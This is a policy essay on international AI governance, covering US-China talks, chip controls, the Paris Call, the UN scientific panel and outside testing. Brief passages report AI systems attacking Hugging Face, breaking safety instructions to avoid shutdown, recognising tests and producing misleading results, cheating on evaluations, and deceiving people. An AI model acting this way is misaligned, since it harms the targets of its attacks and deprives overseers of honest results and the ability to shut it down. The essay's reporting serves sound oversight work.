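The Cold War hotline also began without a shared definition. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963. It used teleprinters, because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech, and operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War, the United States used the line to tell Moscow that its aircraft were flying to help the ship, since warplanes heading towards Egypt could have been mistaken for an attack.

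The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a list of events to report until 1971. The list included any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems. Their hotline had been useful for eight years without such a list, which is a reason not to wait for perfect definitions. But a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas a break-in by an AI model can look just like the ordinary hacking that the United States and China already suspect each other of.

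Another precedent is the two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, treats them as a possible model for AI if the United States and China avoid the centers' limitations. Staff at the centers work around the clock and exchange routine notices, such as those about missile launches, so they have practice before an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. An AI channel could carry regular test messages and notices of minor incidents, which would also show each side what the other considers unacceptable.

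### Chips as a bargaining obstacle

At the New York talks, Greer ruled out discussing US export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. China has consistently wanted to reopen the question of these controls. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200. Bessent calls it second-tier and says Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China develops its own chips.

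On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Renting had let Chinese developers use chips they couldn't import. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that this remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne.

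Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, the controls are worthwhile if they slow Chinese developers down. In July, Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Both views could be right if the controls work in the near term but lose their effect as Chinese factories improve. Bessent thinks those factories are probably many years behind.

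Keeping chips off the agenda made the September agreement easier to reach, because neither side had to make concessions. A larger deal would be harder to reach without discussing chips, because the United States would want China to accept limits and inspections, and access to chips is the most obvious thing it could offer in return. American officials may object that selling chips in exchange for promises would speed up the developers they worry about. But verification benefits for now from a supply chain that runs through a few companies outside China. If China became self-sufficient, inspectors would find it much harder to count chips designed, made and installed there.

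### Suspicion about the talks themselves

According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials defended the AI talks in July by arguing that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to persuade American sceptics, but a Chinese security official might fear exactly that, and American officials have the same reason to worry about what their own side reveals. Inspectors would learn far more than negotiators do, so inspections would be much harder to accept.

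The two governments also disagree about who else should take part. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice in AI governance, and China has been making AI agreements with many of them, while Trump opposes global rules. A channel between the two governments avoids this dispute, but a treaty limiting AI development would have to settle it.

### Small steps between rivals

Rivalry does not rule out every agreement on AI. In the past year, the United States and China agreed on a channel while competing over chips, trade and military power. The American and Soviet governments also set up their hotline during a nuclear arms race. Such measures survive rivalry because neither side has to slow down, and both would suffer if they mistook an accident for an attack. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis of the Beijing summit, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative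 American think tank, predicts that future engagement will limit risks and test commitments without resolving the core conflicts.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also thinks modest steps are possible. The evidence supports her view on warnings and talks. There is little evidence that either government would agree to give up its position in the race, for example by accepting a cap on training compute, because neither has yet made such a concession.

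Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, proposes starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder progress. US officials did something similar in the early 1960s, when they publicly described the idea behind electronic locks for nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks. The equivalent for AI might be methods for keeping a model inside its test environment or detecting when it has left. A rival would gain little advantage from learning these methods, and everyone would be safer if it used them. Tests for hacking ability would be riskier to share, because developers can also use a good test to see which skills to train.

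Chan's proposal would also help with the missing definition. If engineers from both countries reviewed a few real cases, such as the Australian one, and each marked which ones deserved a warning, their governments would soon learn how much they disagreed.

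## Alliances that do not wait for both powers

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on its developers. Some other governments have stopped waiting for them to do so. A small group of like-minded countries can agree on a text in weeks, without the consent of the great power most opposed to it. But most of these countries have no company near the frontier of AI development, so they have to influence developers in other countries.

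### What smaller countries can bargain with

The largest asset of such alliances is their customers. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks if they want to sell there. The EU can demand evaluations and corrections, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in yearly sales. But developers mostly assess their own models. In *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), the French AI safety nonprofit CeSIA notes that nobody can sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without a certificate from an outside body. AI models need no such certificate, and their developers choose what level of risk is acceptable.

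A few countries also control parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes circuit-printing machines, South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools. Together these countries could slow the world's chip production. But the United States already has a lot of influence over what ASML sells. According to Asia Times (2026), it barred the company from selling its most advanced machines to China in 2019 and some older ones in 2023, although the export licences are formally Dutch. ASML's best machines also use light sources made in San Diego, which gives the United States some control over their export.

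Land and electricity give countries weaker leverage. According to the UN panel, countries other than the United States and China have only 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Norway can refuse a permit for a data centre or attach conditions, but the developer can usually build in Texas instead. Skill at testing models is easier to use, because developers often want the help. Britain's AI Security Institute has examined American models that Britain had no power to stop.

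Dependence on American AI gives Washington leverage too. In June 2026 Anthropic restricted foreign nationals' access to some of its most advanced models at the US government's direction, according to Newswav's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies*. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for closer cooperation among democracies and said that several would start building a platform for common AI standards. *Dependance Day ?*, by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, argued that national security concerns, the technology race and rising prices all threatened the promise of AI for everyone. The risk of losing access to the best models in a dispute with Washington gives countries good reason to join an alliance, but equally good reason to avoid provoking the US.

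### What members have to do

The existing groups differ most in what happens to a member that does nothing.

| Group | What members take on | Who checks | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, under the AI Act | Developers selling there assess and reduce serious risks | EU regulators | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Council of Europe convention | States protect human rights and democracy from harm by AI | Each state's own oversight bodies; states also report to one another | No set penalty |
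| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nothing binding; leaders ask for compulsory testing | Nobody | Embarrassment |
| Paris Call | Developers disclose risks and support some outside testing | Nobody named | Embarrassment |
| Network of AI institutes | Institutes share methods and run tests together | The institutes themselves | Nothing |

Norway and Finland led the Call for Control. The version in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and from the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later. The leaders want mandatory testing before release, evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution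 that could verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

These requests are more demanding than anything in the Paris Call. But no company signed, and a prime minister whose country has no frontier developer gives up little by asking for other countries' developers to face tests.

### The text of the Paris Call

Seven weeks later Macron persuaded companies to sign a joint declaration on AI safety and security. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The other signers on it are ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral, and four civil society groups. A list the Government of the Netherlands published the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain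 but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the first list.

The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers are on neither list. Of the five American firms that lead the field, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

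Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could probably keep that promise without changing what it does. Another passage commits all signers to independent evaluation and to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The commitment to standards adds little in a country that has set none.

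The shutdown promise is more concrete. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the model operations they control, including during training and internal use. That would cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, which came from models OpenAI was still evaluating. However, the signers promise only to have these mechanisms, and they name no danger that would oblige them to use them. The mechanisms also can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, which matters because Mistral publishes weights and Hugging Face distributes them.

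The signers "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, which is much weaker than a duty to alert anyone. Governments promise more firmly that whistleblowers should get secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. In a year, anyone will be able to check whether the channels and the repository exist.

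The published copies of the declaration differ slightly. All of them list areas where the signers want urgent results, such as transparency and incident reporting. The copies from the Élysée and the Dutch government also list "verification", but the Canadian copy omits it. The omission is unfortunate, though it may be a clerical error.

CeSIA objected that the Paris Call is too weak, since it sets no deadlines and no common risk limits for companies. In an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), the group called for an agency like the IAEA to set red lines and verify compliance, because it expects companies and governments to abandon, sidestep or ignore voluntary principles.

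Macron justifies the call by arguing that AI already poses "real risks to our collective security" and that everyone involved has to act together. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists the priorities as independent public assessments of risk, faster sharing of alerts, and accountability for developers. The declaration adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. This argument has some merit, since a treaty can't bind OpenAI directly and negotiators would have needed years to produce one. But the signers could have set a date for a first progress report without a treaty, which would have answered part of CeSIA's objection.

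### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, took about two years to negotiate its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, including to countries outside Europe. States that ratify it must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, give people harmed by AI a way to complain, and consider banning uses they find incompatible with those rights.

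The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still comply with international law. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention's duties apply in full to public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Each state can choose whether to apply the same duties to all other companies or take "other appropriate measures". Most advanced AI comes from these other companies. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, might fall under the exception for harmful testing, but any duty to respond would belong to the US government, and only if it had ratified the convention. Even then, it could choose a much lighter measure than the full duties.

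Ten parties signed the convention on the opening day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. None of them ratified it in the first year. The convention enters into force roughly three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino could therefore bring it into force by themselves, though none of them is a leading AI developer.

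Members would report to a conference of all the parties, settle disputes by negotiation, and be free to leave on three months' notice. The convention is legally binding, but with these terms it would restrain a large training run no more than the Paris Call would. It is more useful than the Call in ordinary cases, such as when a welfare office uses AI to refuse claims. A citizen could cite the convention in an argument with the government, and in some countries in court.

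### The institutes that test together

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU pledged to set up AI safety institutes and a network to connect them. China attended but did not join the pledge, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, although two Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments. The network began work that November with institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU.

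In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Dropping the word "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the American institute's name, may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

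The members have run three joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes weekly meetings at which the teams compared their settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. These settings matter because two governments that use different ones can get different scores from the same model and then argue about which of them is wrong.

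The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages such as Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) names participants from every member except the United States. The third tested AI agents, which can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), testers looked for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information in eight languages besides English, and used other language models to judge each agent's full record of actions.

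The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). An agent that helped a fraudster in Kiswahili might therefore pass a test that it would fail in English. The study also found that the network's lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results in every exercise. Kenya wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material and marked answers. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent tests without leading them. Kenya was the only one of the four that did not run any models, so it had to trust the institutes that did.

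The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and finished its first guidance document, which is for independent evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The network can't compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, but it can make it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome result by blaming the evaluator's methods.

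### A British compact and China's partners

Britain wants to take the next step through the G20, which it chairs in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) mentioned the plan on the day of the Paris Call, and three weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham named it the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

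The G20 includes both the United States and China, so agreement there would matter far more than another declaration by like-minded states. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors or permanent staff, and Trump opposed global AI rules as recently as November. Britain could still publish a text without every member's support. There is a precedent from the 2017 summit in Hamburg, where the United States refused to support the Paris climate agreement and the other members reaffirmed it in the same document. A Manchester Compact published this way would look much like the Paris Call with more signers, unless Britain added deadlines and someone to check that they were met.

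China has been building a group of its own. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times. One attraction is that Chinese developers publish the weights of many strong, cheap models, and nobody can withdraw those weights later. Access to American models can end suddenly, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, thinks his country's great strength is using AI in factories, which may interest a developing country more than a debate about superintelligence.

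China also benefits politically. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, accuses Washington of seeking global rules that would permanently disadvantage other nations. Many governments that take no part in the main discussions on AI will find this accusation plausible, whatever they think of China's motives.

### Whether middle powers can move developers

In this debate, a middle power is a country with wealth, skill or a key industry but no leading AI developer. The Call for Control is the closest thing to a middle-power programme that governments have endorsed so far. Researchers and officials have suggested that middle powers go further, either by using their markets and factories as leverage or by building advanced AI together.

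Market leverage works for modest demands. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly sales, a quarter of them in the alliance's countries. If the alliance requires outside tests that cost $200 million, the developer will pay, because refusing would mean losing $12.5 billion in sales. Companies usually sell the same model everywhere, so a test done for European customers would also protect American ones. But if the alliance demands that the developer stop training larger models for a year, the company could lose its lead and much of its $37.5 billion in sales elsewhere. It would probably leave the alliance's markets, or keep selling older models there while training new ones elsewhere. Apple did something similar in 2024, when it held back AI features in the EU because of competition rules.

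Control over chip equipment could in theory support the bigger demand. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all refused to supply factories that served developers without outside testing, no company could ignore them for long. The Netherlands and Japan have signed the Paris Call, but South Korea does not appear on the lists for either the Paris Call or the Call for Control. The threat is also hard to believe because all three countries depend on the United States for defence, their own companies would lose their best customers, and chips already in data centres would keep running for years.

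The other option is for states to develop advanced AI together. In November 2025 a group of European research institutes urged states to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, in a note described by the Paris Peace Forum (2025). A joint developer would protect its members from being cut off and give them first-hand knowledge of how frontier models behave. It would also be expensive, and it might add another team to the race. In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, with μ at 2 and full enmity, two teams take complete precautions, but a third raises the chance of disaster to 33%. A joint laboratory that worked only on safety, or deliberately stayed behind the frontier, would avoid that problem but give its members less independence.

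Allies might get more influence by joining an American project than by competing with it. Forethought's plan would let any four of the eight founding allies block a major decision, and no declaration gives them comparable power. But the United States would have to offer such terms, and at present it has little need to.

Middle powers can therefore probably get developers to test, report and publish more, but they seem unlikely to stop a training run that the US government wants to go ahead.

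### Growing alliances and rival blocs

Supporters of small groups hope that others will join once the rules exist. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit exports of missile technology, is an encouraging precedent. The G7 countries started it in 1987, and it now has 35 members, including Russia and India. But China never joined, and North Korea still built long-range missiles.

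The AI groups have grown less. Only five of the 20 countries on the Finnish list from September were on the Dutch government's November list of Paris signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Governments can still add their names, and Japan and Britain were valuable additions. But the network of institutes still has the ten members it started with two years ago.

The groups could become rival camps. Macron wants democracies to cooperate partly to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes, while China is gathering partners who feel excluded by the West. If each camp writes its own standards, a developer could choose the easier tests, and an incident in one camp might go unreported in the other. Penalties on outsiders can help a single alliance grow, but when there are two they make the division worse, because a country that joins one camp to escape its penalties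 may face the other's.

How much politics should limit a group's membership depends on what the group shares. Members that share chips or model weights have good reason to keep rivals out, since a rival could use them to race ahead in AI. That reason doesn't apply to warnings about a dangerous model or to most methods for testing safeguards. Canada loses nothing if a Chinese hospital also learns how to block an attack, and the hospital's engineers may notice something that Canadian engineers missed. The Paris Call's public repository, if the signers build it, would be a sensible place to start, because governments and developers in both camps could use it without joining anything.

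## What the United Nations can do

The United Nations already includes the American and Chinese camps and almost every country that either might recruit. In August 2025 its General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Neither can make rules, and their mandates exclude military AI.

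### Forty scientists who may not recommend anything

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, held an open call for panel members and chose 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The General Assembly then appointed them for three years. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, excludes UN employees, and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Eight members come from African countries, while the United States and China have two each.

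The United States let the resolution founding the UN's scientific panel on AI pass without a vote, but in February 2026 it demanded a vote on the panel's members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reports.

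The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the resolution gives it no right to test a model or demand a company's data. At the launch of its first report, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and get in the way of the evidence. Ressa said that avoiding recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

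In practice, the boundary is blurry. Two statements by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sound much like advice. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, states and scientists.

The panel presents an annual report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs can meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views. It can also publish short briefs at any time, which may be its most useful power. Its warning about the attack on Hugging Face came out in September, only about two months after the attack.

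### What the panel found

The preliminary report of 1 July 2026 describes very fast progress in AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best models score about 95% on a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023.

Methods for controlling AI have not kept up with its capabilities. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it cites laboratory experiments in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which is a problem for most proposals in this field because they rely on testing.

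The report is more positive about narrow tools, provided that people and institutions are ready to use them. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. This prevented blindness because clinics could treat the patients it found. In a Turkish experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot improved maths practice results by 48%, but the students who used it did worse in a later assessment. A version that gave only hints and guided steps improved practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later assessment results.

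AI also works much worse in some languages than in others. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A test run only in English would miss such errors, which is a practical reason to have scientists from many countries on the panel.

The evidence on AI's economic effects is too weak for firm conclusions. Published forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, such as laws, codes and standards, but little evidence on whether they work.

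Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act now, they may choose badly, and if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to act.

Ressa said the members wrote the report in about six weeks and included only what they could broadly agree on. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That seems plausible, because a group of 40 will tend to drop its most disputed claims. But it could also have dropped disputed claims about benefits.

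### How it compares with the climate panel

People often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also has to inform policy without prescribing it.

| | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 2025 | 1988 |
| Who writes the reports | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Hundreds of volunteer scientists, mostly nominated by governments |
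| Government approval | None | Governments approve each summary line by line |
| Speed | One report a year, plus short briefs | A full assessment every five to eight years, plus special reports |
| Treaties it has influenced | None yet | The 1992 climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement |

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, but it also lets governments remove material. While approving an IPCC summary in 2014, they cut charts that compared emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries, although the full report kept the data. Approval doesn't guarantee acceptance. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report.

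The IPCC's pace would be far too slow for AI. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the slower of the rates the UN panel cites, it would double 12 times in one seven-year IPCC cycle, growing about 4,000-fold. Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The figures in the July report ran only through May, and Ressa said May already felt like a while ago.

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations that led to the climate convention two years later. But agreement on the science didn't make governments ambitious, and the convention required no cuts in emissions. The AI panel also has a harder time getting evidence than climate scientists did, because much of it belongs to the companies that build advanced AI, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air.

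### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met on 6–7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and people from more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had warned against letting the Dialogue become "two days of scripted national statements".

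The main plenary on the first day gave governments two hours and everyone else one hour, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If all had spoken, each delegation would have had 44 seconds and every other organisation less than four. Smaller sessions on four themes gave people more chances to speak, but speakers had to register in advance. Both states and organisations could apply to co-chair these sessions.

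People who didn't get to speak could send written submissions. Governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals sent more than 1,500 during six months of consultations. These fed into the preparations, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to answer them or explain how they affected the result. The result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The summary is not binding, and governments did not negotiate it.

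UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise, if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so investment is essential;
- human rights matter throughout an AI system's life, especially the protection of children;
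- nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

Hardly any government would disagree with anything on this list. It doesn't mention tests before release, incident reports or limits on development, although safe AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes. IISD reports that Guterres had named red lines among his priorities. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says several civil society coalitions also wanted red lines in the summary, including bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical or biological threats worse. None of those bans is among the areas of convergence.

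Poorer countries had more success with the agenda. Two of the four areas stress capacity, which developing countries have long asked for. They want the skills and computers to build and check AI systems, as well as permission to use other people's. At a side event for Latin America and the Caribbean, delegates from the Cayman Islands complained that AI companies were arriving before local people had the training to work for them, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). But a statement that investment is essential doesn't commit any country to pay for it. Neither poorer countries nor civil society can yet point to a decision that the Dialogue changed. Some critics had trouble attending, and the coalitions asked for help with visas.

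The second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, could matter more. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will be used in a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which governments promised both the panel and the Dialogue. The review may also determine whether either continues.

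### Company heads at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, Future of Life Institute, 2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the Council heard from a victim as well as from developers.

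Three executives got the attention of the UN's most powerful body, while more than 1,000 organisations had shared an hour in Geneva. There is a good case for hearing the executives, since they know things about their models that no government does, but they also have a large stake in the rules. Council members choose whom to invite, and a hospital or a group of deepfake victims would find it much harder to get an invitation.

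Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can also bind every UN member without a treaty. In 2004, for example, it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle order them to make developers report serious AI incidents. However, any of the five permanent members could veto this, and the day before the briefing Trump had rejected international schemes to govern AI. Countries outside the Council might also resent 15 governments making law for everyone.

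### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

At the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. He wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so countries could learn from one another. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council this meant common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and accountability for companies.

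Guterres has not made clear whether the framework should be a treaty or a declaration, or who would provide oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Governments could probably agree on a declaration by November 2027, but a treaty by then would be surprising.

The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. This matters for safety because a country without engineers can't check a system before its hospitals start using it. Participants also proposed that regions share pools of AI chips, Xinhua reports. This could fit well with a treaty on advanced AI. Inspectors would find one public data centre easier to monitor than the same chips scattered among many owners, and access to it could be a reward for joining the treaty.

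### How Russia removed the word "negotiate"

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are the clearest recent test of the UN's ability to reach agreement on AI. Countries discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. By September 2026, the members had agreed on a draft text, and more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate a binding agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

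The members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate it within a year. The talks collapsed after an all-night session, just before 5am on 21 November, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

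The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may have no legal force. Russia or any other member can block that instrument too. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

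Supporters can still go around the weapons convention. In 1996, Canada and others left its talks to negotiate a ban on landmines, which they finished the following year. In March 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. But Russia has joined neither treaty, China joined only the one on the arms trade, and the United States never ratified either. The landmine ban still did a lot of good because most countries stopped using mines, but a cap on advanced AI that left out the United States and China would achieve very little.

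### Whether everyone needs to be in the room

The United States objects to more than the panel. A year before Trump's speech, Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. This position suits the United States, whose companies lead the field, but there is also an argument for it. Most General Assembly members would give up little by voting for strict limits, because they have no frontier developer. A majority could slow American companies without being able to stop Chinese ones, and autocracies would have the same vote as democracies.

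Supporters of the UN reply that the risks of advanced AI reach countries that had no part in creating them. Guterres told the Security Council that most states have had little say in the technologies that will shape their futures. Those states would see rules written without them as the work of a cartel, and would have less reason to enforce the rules if a developer moved its chips to their territory.

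Both arguments are good, but they apply to different tasks. Sharing evidence and incident reports doesn't require every government's consent, so including everyone has few drawbacks. A binding limit needs the consent of the United States and China above all, and a forum of 193 states is poorly suited to obtaining it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including stronger terms on peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament talks. The General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. An AI treaty could follow the same order, with poorer countries offering their support in exchange for computing power and training. They should probably ask to receive these up front, because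 the nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to pursue disarmament talks.

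## Outside testers and dissenting staff

Two groups of critics sometimes see a model and its developer's records before a release, which the UN panel does not. Outside testers are bodies independent of the developer that examine its models or conduct. Dissenting staff are employees who think their company is making a mistake.

Many outside tests take place in the last weeks before a launch. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the weeks before its 2025 launch. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose but also showed the model cheating many times, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR's confidence also rested partly on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist of assurances. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

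A bad test result can lead a developer to change a model. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British testing group, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because the model deceived people too readily. The advice was not binding, but Anthropic kept working on the model and released a later version that May.

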